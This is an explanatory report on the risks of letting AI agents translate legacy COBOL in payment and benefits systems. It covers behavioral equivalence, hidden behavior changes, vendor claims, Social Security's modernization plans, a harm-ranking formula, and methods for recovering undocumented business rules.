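# Risks of letting AI agents rewrite legacy code in critical infrastructure

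## Old business code and what it means for AI to rewrite it

Legacy code is old software that an organization still runs every day although most of its authors and documentation are gone. Much of the legacy code behind bank accounts, public benefits and utility bills is written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. Much of the COBOL runs on mainframes, large central computers that handle very high volumes of transactions and overnight jobs. Organizations have wanted to move off these systems for decades but have mostly found the work slow and expensive. AI agents have made it cheaper. An AI agent is a language model that reads files, writes code, runs tools and repeats these steps until it marks the task as done. It can turn a COBOL program into Java or C# in a fraction of the time a team of programmers needs. But the new program can compile, pass its tests and still pay some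 people a different amount from before, or on a different day.

*COBOL still runs critical business systems* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that a mainframe can run several languages and COBOL can run on other machines. The two go together because so many high-volume systems used both. COBOL reads a little like English, as in an example from GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, ADD TOTAL-SALES TO ANNUAL-REVENUE. Two features of COBOL matter a lot for translation. First, the programmer fixes how many digits an amount has before and after the decimal point, and the machine keeps exactly those digits. The ordinary fractional numbers in many newer languages can only approximate ten cents. Second, COBOL records typically have a fixed width, so a program finds a field by counting characters.

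### One payment, from application to bank file

An online transaction is a single request that a program handles immediately. For example, when a clerk at the U.S. Social Security Administration (SSA) enters a retirement claim, a program looks up the person's record, checks the claim, stores the result and responds while the clerk waits. In 2012 the agency still relied on COBOL for its core processing of retirement and disability claims, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Software Modernization* (2012).

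The payment goes out later, through a batch job, a program that runs on a schedule over a whole file of records. The Social Security Administration's *Direct Deposit for Title II and Title XVI* (2026), a chapter of its operating manual, describes the route. Each processing center sends its domestic retirement, survivor and disability payments to the Treasury in one file. The Treasury passes them to a Federal Reserve Bank, which sends them to the recipients' banks through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the American network for bank-to-bank payments. The money has to be available when the bank opens on the payment date. Along the way, the Treasury checks bank routing numbers against a master list that it updates monthly, according to its *Green Book*.

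The payment date alone depends on many rules. Beneficiaries are paid on the 3rd of the month or on the second, third or fourth Wednesday. If the 3rd is a Saturday, Sunday or federal holiday, payment moves to the last day before it that is none of these. Beneficiaries abroad are always assigned to the 3rd, and if one person on a record is assigned to the 3rd, everyone else on that record is too. Someone who draws on both of the program's trust funds gets two separate payments.

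Every record in an ACH file is 94 characters long, according to MACHA (2024), a payments association. Nacha's *ACH File Overview* shows that the first character gives the record type: 1 opens the file, 5 opens a batch, 6 is a payment, 7 carries extra details and 8 closes the batch. Software finds each field by its position because the fields have no labels. In an older notice about Supplemental Security Income payments, the Treasury's Financial Management Service placed the Social Security number in positions 40 to 48 and the payment type information in 49 to 54. A program that shifted the number one place to the right would, without making any character look out of place, put its last digit where the bank's software expects the payment type.

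### How much of this code exists

Some figures cover specific organizations. Robert Klopp, then chief information officer of the Social Security Administration, said in Route Fifty's *Rewriting business processes key to SSA modernization* (2016) that the agency had about 60 million lines of COBOL in production. PYMNTS's *DOGE Plans to Update Outdated SSA Coding Language* reports that a federal team planned to move this code to another language in 2025. Bankdata, which runs the systems of eight Danish banks with over 30% of the country's market, has more than 70 million lines of code on its mainframe, according to Microsoft's *How We Use AI Agents for COBOL Migration and Mainframe Modernization* (2025). The US government's student aid system dates from 1973 and has about a million lines of COBOL, Fortune reported in 2023. In a survey of 200 British banks cited by TechRound, 16% still used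 software from the 1960s and nearly 40% ran code from the 1970s, though not necessarily in COBOL.

The well-known figures are much less reliable. IBM (2024) repeats that COBOL handles 95% of ATM transactions. Skinner (2024), in *Anyone want to hire an old man who knows COBOL?*, repeats the figure from *PC Magazine*, which took it from a 2022 journal article. The unnamed critic who wrote the website Cobsolete traces it to a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users by DataPro, which Gartner bought that year. If that is right, the 95% describes mainframe owners who processed card transactions in the 1990s, not a share of the world's cash machines. The critic clearly dislikes COBOL and guesses at some of the detail, so this account is plausible but not settled.

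The "billions of lines" have a similar history. According to Cobsolete, Gartner estimated in 1995 that repairing the year-2000 bug would cost $300 billion at a dollar a line. Readers took this to mean that 300 billion lines of code existed, and then assigned half or more of them to COBOL. Today GitHub gives 200 billion lines, *What is COBOL modernization?*, an IBM explainer (Caballar and Stryker, 2025), gives 250 billion, and the software company OpenText gave Fortune a range of 220 to 800 billion. The daily value of the transactions is $3 trillion in the headline that Skinner quotes and $3 billion in IBM's version, probably because of three dropped zeros. None of these totals is reliable enough to support an argument about risk, but the counts for single institutions are both reliable and large enough.

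### Ways to replace it

Migration means moving a working system to new code, a new platform or a new product. The mildest form, rehosting, moves the code unchanged to new hardware. Even this usually takes some adjustment. Caballar and Stryker mention changing how data is accessed, adding connecting software and recompiling the COBOL for its new environment. The business rules stay the same, so any differences in behavior come from the environment around them.

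A second method is translation by fixed rules. A converter has a pattern for each kind of COBOL statement and applies it the same way every time, so an error in a pattern recurs wherever the pattern applies, which makes it easier to find. But the output is ugly code that programmers call "JOBOL", meaning Java with the structure of COBOL. GitHub's Andrea Griffiths writes that at several organizations, consultants ran such tools, handed over thousands of lines and left, and the staff could not maintain the code.

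AI translation aims to produce readable Java, so the model restructures the program as it translates. Two runs on the same program can produce different code. This loses the converter's main advantage, because one correct translation is only weak evidence that the next will be correct, and reviewers can no longer match the old and new code statement by statement.

An organization can also ignore the old code and write a new system from requirements, a statement of what the system should do. This loses every rule that nobody documented, and Nordqvist notes that some rules may exist in full only in the code and the records it has processed. Or the organization can buy a package, a vendor's ready-made product, and fit its data and procedures to it. Some results will then differ from the old system's by design, and the organization has to find out which ones. Many organizations keep the old core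 for now and put modern interfaces around it.

### What the agent does

An agent translating code first reads the source files and maps their dependencies, meaning which programs call which and which share a copybook, COBOL's name for a reusable file of record layouts. It then writes the new code, compiles it and runs tests. If something fails, it reads the error message, changes the code and tries again. It reports when the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. Because the agent stops once the tests pass, it fixes only the mistakes that a test exposes.

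Microsoft has published one design in detail, which its engineers developed with Bankdata. Their first attempts, in late 2024, were plain chats with GPT-4 and produced a mixture of educated guesses and "hallucinational gibberish". In the version that Microsoft described in July 2025, a controller program collects the COBOL files and passes them through specialized agents in a fixed order:

1. COBOLAnalyzerAgent extracts each program's data definitions, logic and database access.
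2. DependencyMapperAgent works out how programs and copybooks connect, and draws the diagram.
3. JavaConverterAgent takes that analysis and writes the Java.

The controller then saves the files and generates a report.

The published converter code implements little of the second half of the full loop. It retries up to three times, but only when the model service times out or a content filter blocks the request, not when the translation is wrong. The instructions to the model contain eight guidelines on matters such as class structure, data types, error handling and comments, but none requires the Java to produce the same results as the COBOL. The engineers wanted the results to match, and they concluded that tests were crucial for checking the agents' output. GitHub's diagram of the workflow accordingly has a test generator before the converter and human validation after it.

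Azure-Samples' *Legacy Modernization Agents*, Microsoft's public repository for the project, holds a newer version. It adds a BusinessLogicExtractorAgent, which writes out rules in plain language ("Account number must be 10 digits") before any conversion. Staff can check these rules, and the full pipeline also feeds them to the converter, so the method now partly translates the code and partly rewrites it from recovered requirements. None of the seven steps in the end-to-end flow runs the converted program against the COBOL original, so whoever adopts the design has to build that comparison separately.

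Large programs are also harder to translate. In 2025 the agents lost coherence when they received too much text, and the team could follow chains of program calls only three levels deep. Models have improved a great deal since, and the newer version keeps dependencies in a database, but it still cuts any file of more than 3,000 lines or 150,000 characters into pieces. While the model works on one piece, it has the previous three in full and the older ones compressed to 30% of their size. By the time it translates the end of a long program, it may therefore have only a shortened version of a condition near the beginning.

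People are involved in choosing the programs, confirming the extracted rules, and accepting the finished code. Confirming the rules, which falls to experts, is easy to do badly. In Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), one of the company's engineers describes a customer with 150 COBOL modules whose experts had picked a "fairly isolated" one as a trial. The agent wrote more than 2,500 words about it in five minutes. Asked whether this was what they expected, the experts skimmed the first 10 or 20 lines and said it looked good at first glance. The engineer recommends giving the expert one extracted rule at a time to confirm or correct, which takes no longer and produces a result that someone can act on. The same engineer had argued in January, in Microsoft's *The Realities of Application Modernization with Agentic AI (Early 2026)* (2026), that converting code is usually the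 easiest part of the job and that an agent's early account of a system is a set of hypotheses.

### What "the same behavior" means

The standard for a faithful translation is behavioral equivalence. Treat a system as something that takes an input x and a stored state s, and produces an output and a new stored state. The old and new systems are equivalent if, for every permitted input x and every permitted state s,

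old(x, s) = new(x, s)

where each side stands for the pair (output, next state). In the benefits example, x is the night's changes together with the date, s is the master file of beneficiaries, the output is the payment file, and the next state is the updated master file. The next state belongs in the definition because the following run starts from it. A program can pay the right amount in March, store a wrong running total, and pay the wrong amount in April.

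Passing the tests is a far weaker condition, because the same equation has to hold only for a finite list of inputs and states. A ten-digit amount field has ten billion possible values, so a million tests with different amounts cover one in ten thousand of them, before anyone varies the date or another field. Good testers choose values near the points where one rule stops applying and another starts. But they have to know where those points are, and with legacy code the only complete record of them is often the code itself.

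The rule about the 3rd of the month shows how long a translation error can go unnoticed. Suppose a translated program correctly moves a weekend date back to Friday but never checks whether that Friday is a holiday. For payments due on the 3rd, the mistake matters only when New Year's Day is a Friday. That happened in 2021 and will happen next in 2027, when January's payment should be dated Thursday, December 31, 2026, but the faulty program would date it January 1. Someone who compared the two programs on all 71 monthly dates from February 2021 through December 2026 would find no difference. Microsoft's engineer also says that compiling is the bare minimum, unit tests (small tests of single pieces of code) cover the paths they explicitly test, and even running both systems on live traffic shows only that the new one is right for today's workload.

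The faulty holiday check is a hidden behavior change, which is a difference in results between the old and new systems that nobody intended and no check has flagged. When a system stops, staff and customers notice quickly and somebody starts fixing it. After a hidden change, however, payments still go through, the totals may look normal, and each wrong record goes into the next run.

An intended correction also breaks equivalence, as it should, because the definition treats the old system as right even where it has been wrong for thirty years. It differs from a hidden change because someone decided on it, wrote it down and told the people it affects. In January 2013, the Treasury moved the Social Security payments due on the 3rd to a new processing system. It announced beforehand, in the U.S. Treasury's *Upcoming Changes to Social Security ACH Benefit Payments*, that the originating routing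 number and the company name and identification number would change. It also warned banks that the changes could affect them, depending on how they used those fields to post payments to accounts. Even with this warning, the Treasury had to issue a follow-up notice promising to correct an issue in time for the February 1 payments.

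## Deciding whether to translate, and which programs first

No set of tests covers every input, so every translation carries some risk of a hidden behavior change. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the drawbacks of the alternatives, which are leaving the code where it is, moving it unchanged, or replacing it.

### What each option costs

Leaving the code alone costs money, though it can look free because nobody has to approve a project. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, identified the ten federal legacy systems most in need of modernization. Running them cost about $337 million a year, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2023). Six years after the list appeared, agencies had finished only three of the ten projects, FedScoop reported.

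In July 2025 GAO named 11 of the 69 systems it had reviewed as the new priorities. Eight use outdated languages, four have unsupported hardware or software, and seven run with known security vulnerabilities. Translation directly fixes only the outdated language. An agency can replace old hardware and keep the code, and a faithful translation may preserve security flaws. GAO (2025) also puts federal spending on technology at more than $100 billion a year, about 80% of it for existing systems, but that share includes upkeep of new systems, so it overstates what agencies spend on old code.

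Rehosting is quick and can lower hardware costs, but the organization still needs people who can read COBOL. Some companies have called former employees back from retirement when a system needed maintenance, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025). IBM also has a product for organizations that stay on the mainframe, COBOL Elevate for z/OS (the mainframe's operating system), which went on sale in September 2026. Nordqvist treats it as a sign that the market prefers gradual change to wholesale replacement.

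AI can also lower the cost of keeping legacy code. Insurance Journal reports that Euroclear, a Brussels company that keeps the record of €41 trillion in assets, is testing AI to document its existing code before the engineers who know it retire. A mistake in that documentation can change a customer's balance only if someone acts on it.

Translation and replacement cost money now and may save it later. The federal Technology Modernization Fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 such projects by June 2025. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) reports that 24 of them were expected to save $1.06 billion in total but had saved $13.5 million so far. GAO does not find this surprising, because projects that account for 98.3% of the expected total are not due to produce their savings until fiscal 2027 or later. It is more worrying that four of the six finished projects with savings targets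 missed them or were on course to miss them, partly because moving the systems cost more than planned.

A rough calculation shows why cheaper translation changes the decision. Suppose a system costs $34 million a year to run and a new one would halve that. A $100 million migration would pay for itself in about six years, and a $45 million one in less than three. Many projects that made no financial sense in 2022 now do, including some on systems where a mistake would hurt a lot of people.

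### Anthropic, IBM and the cost barrier

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made the case for translating legacy code with AI agents in *COBOL modernization with AI*, published on February 23, 2026. It argued that modernization had stalled for years because understanding the old code cost more than rewriting it. Its agent, Claude Code, can read the whole codebase, trace which programs run when, and find links that a list of program calls would miss, such as two programs that affect each other only through a shared file. Staff then choose the order of work, and the agent translates one component at a time while old and new code run side by side. Anthropic says this takes "quarters instead of years". IBM, which makes the mainframes, lost about 13% of its market value that day, its worst fall since October 2000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics*.

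IBM's software chief replied the same day in *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026), which argued that translating code is different from modernizing a platform. A mainframe application depends on an operating system, transaction manager, database, security software and message queues, and rewriting it in Java does not supply any of these. Thomas says the real work is redesigning the data, replacing the runtime environment and keeping transactions intact.

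Both companies are selling something, so it is worth checking how far each argument goes. Anthropic's depends on how much of a project's cost lies in understanding the code. Call that share a, and let r be the part of the work that AI removes. The project then costs

1 − a × r

of what it did before. Helpfully, IBM supplies a value for r. One of its customers, the National Organization for Social Insurance, cut the time to find superfluous COBOL from about eight hours to about 30 minutes, a reduction of up to 94%. If understanding makes up 60% of the cost, the bill falls to 44% of the original. If it makes up 30%, the bill falls only to 72%. Anthropic calls understanding the most expensive step but gives no share. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that a bank system that once cost over $100 million to modernize now costs "well less than half" of that, which would fit the higher share,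 but McKinsey also sells a tool for the job. And finding unused code is one of the easier parts of understanding a system, so 94% is probably too generous for the whole.

Cutting the time staff spend working with a system from years to months may also remove an unrecognized safeguard. Analysts who spent years mapping a system learned where its exceptions were, so they could recognize a wrong result. Anthropic has the AI draft preliminary tests of whether the new code's outputs match the old code's, and leaves the staff to decide whether those tests are enough. This division of labor is sensible, but the staff now have to make that decision with less experience of the system.

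Thomas is right that a translated program is incomplete. When a COBOL program on a mainframe records a payment, the transaction manager ensures that either every part of the update takes effect or none does. The Java version needs another component to do this, and without one, the same instructions can leave different data stored. But Thomas's claim that translation captures "almost none of the actual complexity" is too strong for a benefits system, where thousands of eligibility and payment rules are in the code itself. Thomas also estimates that about 40% of COBOL runs on Windows, Linux and other ordinary platforms, where most of the argument about mainframes does not apply.

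The mainframe's reliability also matters less to customers than IBM's figures suggest. IBM advertises up to "eight nines" of availability, or about a third of a second of downtime a year. Yet the US Social Security Administration, which runs its core applications on mainframes, closed its online accounts for 29 hours every week, or 17% of the time, until 2025.

IBM and Anthropic disagree less than they seemed to in February. *IBM vs. Anthropic* (Ashley, 2026) points out that IBM's own coding tool, Project Bob, targets the same COBOL work and includes Claude among its models. Both companies expect AI to read and restructure COBOL, and they differ mostly over where the result should run. Neither post gives an error rate for translated programs, the number a benefits agency would need most.

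### Social Security's plans

The Social Security Administration has been deciding what to do about its COBOL since at least 2017. That October, its *IT Modernization Plan* committed the agency to replacing its core systems, many of them over 30 years old, in a five-year program. An official named Brune described a sound method to Federal News Network, in which staff would break each mainframe application into pieces, convert the code and compare the results with those of the old system.

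The management was weaker. GAO found that the plan for one of the legacy systems had no milestones for the whole effort and no description of what would happen to the old components afterwards. In June 2020, after the pandemic increased the need for online services, SSA revised the plan, adding some investments and pausing others. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Legacy Systems Modernization and Movement to Cloud Services* (2024), an audit by Ernst & Young, found that seven years after the plan began, SSA had no approved strategy for modernizing, replacing or retiring legacy systems and no adequate process for identifying and tracking them. SSA had also not kept planning and cost records for some of the sampled projects. It agreed with all eight recommendations.

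In March 2025, Wired reported a much faster plan. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk, intended to move the agency off COBOL within months, according to SiliconANGLE's *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration's software* (2025). Translating all 60 million lines in six months would have meant about 330,000 lines a day. No staff could read code that fast, so the safety of the payments would have depended almost entirely on automated tests.

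The agency's data storage was also an obstacle. The agency stores its data with MADAM, a system it built in the 1980s in COBOL and assembler, a language tied closely to the machine. The core programs issue Social Security numbers and manage payments, according to *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*, Reader Supported News' repost of the Wired article. A translation of these programs would have to replace MADAM or continue to work with it, so Thomas's point about everything around the code fully applies here.

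On April 17, Democrats on the House Oversight Committee asked the agency's Office of the Inspector General to investigate. Representative Gerald Connolly cited a whistleblower who said that the agency planned to replace its COBOL in weeks or months without adequate preparation. But a week later Bloomberg reported an AI-assisted upgrade that would take three years and cost about $1 billion. According to Insurance Journal's copy of the report, this information came from one person with knowledge of the matter, and the agency did not respond. This schedule and budget are at least more plausible. They work out to about $17 a line and about 55,000 lines a day, which is still fast for a system that pays some 70 million people.

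Two Democratic senators, Warren and Wyden, warned the Social Security Administration's commissioner against letting DOGE staff without COBOL experience bypass the existing plan. By September 2025, the complaint was almost the opposite. In *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security*, Hager (2025) found that DOGE had ignored upgrades the agency urgently needed. Hager drew on dozens of insiders and 15 hours of interviews with Leland Dudek, the agency's former acting head. Members of the DOGE team had meanwhile taken permanent jobs at the agency, including its top technology posts.

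As of late 2026, the Social Security Administration's published plans do not show either version of the rewrite. Its fiscal 2026 technology spending plan totals $2.1 billion, and none of its investments is identified as replacing COBOL. A three-year, $1 billion project would average $333 million a year, more than any line in the plan except data centers and cloud services. The agency could have split the work among several lines, such as the $133 million for "other product development", so the lack of a dedicated line does not prove that no work is under way. The plan does include $61 million for claims intake and $30 million for a shared data layer, both of which are newer software around the core.

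The Social Security Administration requests $1.9 billion for technology in its *FY 2027 President's Budget*, with around two-thirds of the non-staff part going to maintain existing data centers, networks and phone systems. In August 2026 the agency was still asking companies for advice on the staff and infrastructure for an AI strategy (Edwards, 2026, *SSA Seeks Industry Input on Enterprise AI Strategy*). In October it announced the best performance in its history, citing gains in phone waits, office waits, online transactions and disability claims (*Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History*, 2026), all of which can improve without changes to its core systems.

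The Social Security Administration says in its *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* that it is modernizing over several years and will build changes recommended by auditors into the new systems instead of the old ones. This avoids doing the work twice, but the new programs will differ from the old ones on purpose in many places, so anyone comparing the two will have to separate intended changes from mistakes. Translating first and making the improvements afterwards would avoid this problem but delay the improvements.

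### Two migrations that worked

The UK Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most other benefits in Britain, ran its older benefit systems on VME, a mainframe operating system from the 1970s. By the early 2020s, it had finished moving them to Linux servers. The department kept the programs in COBOL, adapted them to a newer compiler and moved the data into a modern database.

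Keeping the language made the project much smaller, because when a result differed, staff could check the compiler, the database or the job schedule before suspecting the eligibility rules. Afterward, the department still had old code and needed people to maintain it.

The New York Times moved its home-delivery system from COBOL to Java. The system dated from 1979 and handled billing, customer accounts and delivery routes. According to the blog of Amazon Web Services, which now hosts the system, it had more than two million lines of COBOL and 600 batch jobs. The newspaper tried to rewrite it by hand between 2006 and 2009 and failed. In 2015 it chose an automated converter from Modern Systems, and the Java version went into service in 2017.

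The hand rewrite and the conversion are useful to compare because they had the same starting point. A converter reproduces what the old program does, so the newspaper did not have to rediscover and restate every rule, and it could check the new system's output against the old one's. Its system was also about a thirtieth of the size of Social Security's, and most mistakes in a newspaper bill can be corrected with a credit the following month. The two years it took to convert two million lines can't be scaled up to estimate the time for 60 million, because the number of links between programs tends to grow faster than the number of programs.

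### What the case record can show

We can learn little about AI translation from either success. The British move kept the same programming language, and the newspaper's converter followed fixed rules, so its output didn't vary between runs as a language model's does. AI translation projects can still use the same method of holding behavior constant and comparing the new system against the old one.

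The famous failures of system replacement are limited evidence about the risks of translating code. The British bank TSB moved to a different platform, while Canada's Phoenix payroll system and Queensland Health's payroll system in Australia were package replacements. These cases show how much harm a bad switch can do and how managers behave under a deadline. They cannot show how often translated code goes wrong, because nobody translates the old code in a package replacement. The errors come from configuration, data conversion and training as well as programming.

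Selective reporting makes the record even harder to interpret. Vendors publicize the projects that went well, and companies that abandon a migration rarely announce it. Suppose that 60 of 100 migrations succeed, and that the public learns of half the successes and a tenth of the failures. With 30 known successes and 4 known failures, the success rate would appear to be 88% instead of 60%. Public disasters bias the record in the other direction, because governments hold inquiries into them and write reports hundreds of pages long. Nobody can calculate how far the two biases offset each other.

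A better record starts from a list drawn up before the outcomes were known. GAO's review of the Technology Modernization Fund comes close, because it counts all 68 unclassified projects, including the seven that agencies canceled and the 37 that were never expected to save money. It gives a more realistic picture than vendors' case studies. But it measures savings, not whether payments were correct, so a project that underpaid a few thousand people could still appear as a success. Like any record, it also misses behavior changes that nobody has found.

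### Ranking programs by harm

For an organization that decides to translate, Anthropic recommends starting with a component that has clear boundaries and moderate complexity. This lowers the chance of an error but does not limit the harm if one occurs. The program that moves a payment date off a holiday might be small and isolated, yet it determines when millions of people get their money.

A simple rule ranks programs by harm:

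harm = people affected per day × size of error × days until noticed × difficulty of reversal

Multiplying the people per day by the days gives the number of wrong payments before anyone notices. Multiplying that number by the size of the error gives the money involved. The last factor is a judgment, for which a short scale is enough: 1 if the next run can correct the error automatically, 2 if staff have to contact people or other institutions, and 5 if people may have spent the money or gone without it in ways a later payment does not repair.

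A fairly large test could easily miss an error that occurs in 0.01% of cases. In a benefits program with 70 million monthly payments, that error would affect 7,000 people a month, or about 233 a day. Social Security's budget implies an average benefit of about $1,955 a month in fiscal 2026, so an error of $100 is roughly 5% of a payment. Few people can recalculate their own benefit, so such an error could plausibly last a year. For comparison, suppose a bank makes three million payments a day and sometimes sends $200 twice, and a utility sends two million bills a month and sometimes overcharges by $40. In this example, the bank's error lasts two days, because customers check their balances, and the utility's lasts 90 days.

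| Program | People per day | Size of error | Days until noticed | Difficulty of reversal | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank payments | 300 | $200 | 2 | 2 | 240,000 |
| Monthly benefits | 233 | $100 | 360 | 5 | 42 million |
| Utility billing | 6.7 | $40 | 90 | 1 | 24,000 |

The benefits program scores 175 times as high as the bank's, although it affects fewer people a day and its error is half the size. Nearly all of the difference comes from how long the error goes unnoticed. The assumptions are rough, but large changes to them don't alter the order. If staff noticed the benefits error within 30 days and could reverse it automatically, the score would still be 700,000, nearly three times the bank's.

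The score counts wrong payments without showing how many people they affect. If the same 7,000 people lose $100 every month, they bear all 84,000 of the year's wrong payments, which is worse for each of them than a single loss. Averages can also hide the most serious errors. A program that wrongly refuses a claim takes away the whole $1,955, and a utility program that wrongly marks a bill as unpaid may get somebody's electricity cut off. It is therefore better to score each kind of error separately and rank the program by its worst plausible error.

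The rule also assumes that the error happens, so a proper comparison requires multiplying each program's score by the chance of a mistake, which is higher for long programs with many links to others. Programs with a low score and a low chance of a mistake should go first, because the team can learn from its mistakes there while doing little harm. A high-harm program should wait until the team has a record of its own errors. If such a program runs on hardware that the manufacturer no longer supports, the organization can rehost it now and translate it later.

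The number of days before someone notices an error is also the easiest factor to change. An agency cannot reduce the number of people it pays, but each month it can independently recalculate a sample of benefits that includes the rare kinds of case. If that catches the error in 30 days instead of 360, the harm falls to a twelfth.

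## Finding out what the old system does

Once an organization has picked a program to translate, it has to find out what the program does today. The team can learn most of this from the source code, but some of it is in the files and tables around the program, and some is in the habits of the staff who handle its results. If the team misses a rule at this stage, they will probably neither build it nor test for it.

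### From inventory to confirmed rules

The work starts with an inventory. It has to include the COBOL programs and their copybooks, along with the schedule and job scripts that set the order of the programs and the files they use. On IBM mainframes, these scripts are usually written in Job Control Language (JCL). The inventory also has to include every file or message exchanged with other organizations, and the control tables, where staff can change values such as benefit rates and holiday dates without a programmer. A wrong value in a control table can change a payment as easily as a wrong line of COBOL, but a search of the source code won't find it.

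An AI model that receives a single program has none of this. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, a copy of a vendor's post, warns that the model's output looks reasonable but misses the dependencies, and recommends extracting them first with conventional software. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) describes using this order on 3.4 million lines of COBOL from a financial company. A parser, which breaks code into its grammatical parts, mapped the calls, files and data fields, and an OpenAI model turned that map into plain-language rules. In informal trials, the model invented more when it worked without the parser.

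Next, the team has to check that the source code matches the program in production. Someone may have made an emergency fix to the running program years ago without updating the source, or changed the source without deploying the change. Staff can recompile the source with the original compiler and settings and compare the result with the running program, ignoring date stamps. If that compiler is gone, they can use a different one, run the recompiled program on archived input from a past night, and compare its output files with the ones production created that night. This is weaker evidence, because one night's input exercises only some of the code, and a different compiler can change results such as rounding.

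The team then traces which code runs. A parser can often identify code that no path through the program can reach. To find code that could run but hasn't lately, the team needs production logs. Such code may still matter, since a branch for a New Year's Day that falls on a Friday can go unused for years. The team can use a year of logs to choose candidates for removal, but needs more evidence before removing them.

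Extraction turns the remaining code into a list of rules, each with its conditions, its effect and the lines it came from. Staff who know the work then confirm the rules one at a time. They should include both programmers and the people who handle claims or bills, since the latter know what happens to cases the program rejects. It also helps to ask the staff for their strangest cases before they see the list, because they are more likely to notice a wrong rule on it than a missing one.

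### Rules that exist only in the code

A rule can remain in legacy code after every explanation of it has been lost. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a telecom company's system that had for fifteen years exempted certain suspended accounts from a restriction. A translated version compiled but silently dropped the exemption.

Courts and legislatures create many such rules for particular groups. A 2017 federal settlement set how Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had to handle suspected fraud (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The agency later told auditors that its system allowed a stop on payments when information conflicted, but described this rule as applying to programs other than those under the CARES Act, the 2020 pandemic relief law (Michigan Unemployment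 Insurance Agency, 2023). A programmer who finds that distinction in 2040 may well take it for a mistake. Staff also create rules, such as entering 99 in a spare field to hold a payment for someone in a care home. If a programmer then changed the system to recognize 99, the only record of the rule may be one IF statement.

Consider an invented benefits program that pays 900,000 people an average of $1,200 a month. It subtracts half of any other pension from the benefit. In 1996 the agency settled a lawsuit by people who had claimed between 1988 and 1990 on the strength of its own wrong advice, and promised never to apply the reduction to them. A programmer gave these people the code K and added one line:

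IF OFFSET-CODE = "K" MOVE ZERO TO PENSION-OFFSET

The settlement went to the legal archive, nobody updated the manual, and the programmer retired. By 2026, 1,200 of these people are still alive.

A team that writes a clean new program from the manual will leave out code K. Someone with another pension of $600 a month then loses $300 a month. If that loss is typical, the group loses $360,000 a month, but total payments fall by only 0.03%, too little for anyone to notice in the accounts. A test of 500 randomly chosen recipients has about a 51% chance of including nobody from the group.

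The recovery steps give the team several chances to find the exception. The parser finds a value, K, that the manual doesn't explain. The production log shows that the line runs 1,200 times a month, so it isn't dead code. Someone then has to ask the legal department for the reason, which neither the parser nor the log can supply.

### Preserve, correct or retire

Each oddity needs a recorded decision. The organization can preserve it, correct it or retire it, and a register should hold the evidence, the decision and the name of the person who made it. For the invented program, three entries might look like this:

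| What the team found | What explains it | Decision | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code K cancels the pension reduction for 1,200 people | The 1996 settlement | Preserve | Legal department |
| People who move county mid-month get $4 too much | Nothing in law or policy | Correct, from an announced date | Head of benefits policy |
| A branch pays a heating supplement that ended in 1983 | The law has changed, and no claim can reach the branch | Retire | Head of benefits policy |

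Someone responsible for the policy should sign off on the recovered rules, since a programmer has no authority to decide who gets a benefit. An AI agent has no such authority either, and removing an odd branch while translating the code could change who gets the benefit. Kalohia calls recovered rules "review candidates, not approved policies", because old code can contain policies that are outdated or unfair.

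The register also makes later comparisons between the old and new systems easier to interpret. Testers can turn each preserved oddity into a test case and each correction into an expected difference. The team should treat any other difference as a mistake until somebody explains it.

### How well AI describes COBOL

In the evaluations from 2025 and 2026, omissions were a bigger problem than inventions. In *Enhancing COBOL Code Explanations*, Lei, Zou and colleagues (2025) had AI models explain code from 14 open-source projects. Two of the researchers then compared 54 explanations with the original programmers' comments. On average, the explanations covered 77% of what the comments described and scored 0.995 out of 1 for avoiding invention. The coverage figure probably overstates how well the models recovered the code's rules, because the median comment in the reference set was ten words long.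 An explanation could get full marks without mentioning an exception that the programmer had left out of the comment. The method also explained long files by combining explanations of smaller pieces, so an omission in one piece could carry over into the explanation of the whole file.

The parts that AI summaries leave out are often the ones that matter most in a migration. In *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026), specialists with at least 15 years of mainframe experience judged AI summaries of a demonstration credit card system. The paper describes a sample of 100 pieces of code, but its results add up to 30. The specialists rejected 8 of the 30 summaries or sent them back for review. Eight summaries had systematic omissions: three left out file error handling, three left out branches for unusual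 cases, and two described data checks incompletely. One summary described a paragraph of code only as "generates reports", although the code produced three kinds of report with different selection rules.

Colombo and colleagues also tested a way to decide which summaries need a human reader. It combines the model's own certainty with a second AI judgment of how much of the code the summary covers. Seventeen summaries scored high, and the specialists accepted 16 of them. The filter is useful, but it let through one bad summary from 30 pieces of code. At that rate, a system with 60,000 paragraphs of COBOL would have about 2,000 bad summaries that nobody had read. A sample of 30 is too small to estimate the rate precisely, and the method can't detect an error that the summarizing and judging models share.

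*Using GenAI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL Code* (Kalohia and Liubushak, 2025) is the study closest to real conditions. Two experts judged 93% of the sampled rules correct, with a third settling disagreements. That figure covers only rules the tool produced, not those it missed, and the paper lists missing rules among the main failures. The tool cut the work from about 10,900 hours to 3,300. By the paper's count, it made 5,950 errors, compared with 5,492 for manual analysis, so it was nearly as accurate in less than a third of the time. However, the paper also promotes a tool for the same job from EPAM, a software company, so this isn't a disinterested test.

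Running the original program is a better check on AI documentation than asking another model to judge it. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026) extracted claims about behavior from AI documentation of 200 COBOL programs and ran the programs to test them. Five AI systems scored between 86% and 92% overall. The benchmark penalizes vague documentation and counts references to nonexistent variables as critical failures. But running the programs can test only the extracted claims, so documentation could describe everything else correctly and still leave out code K.

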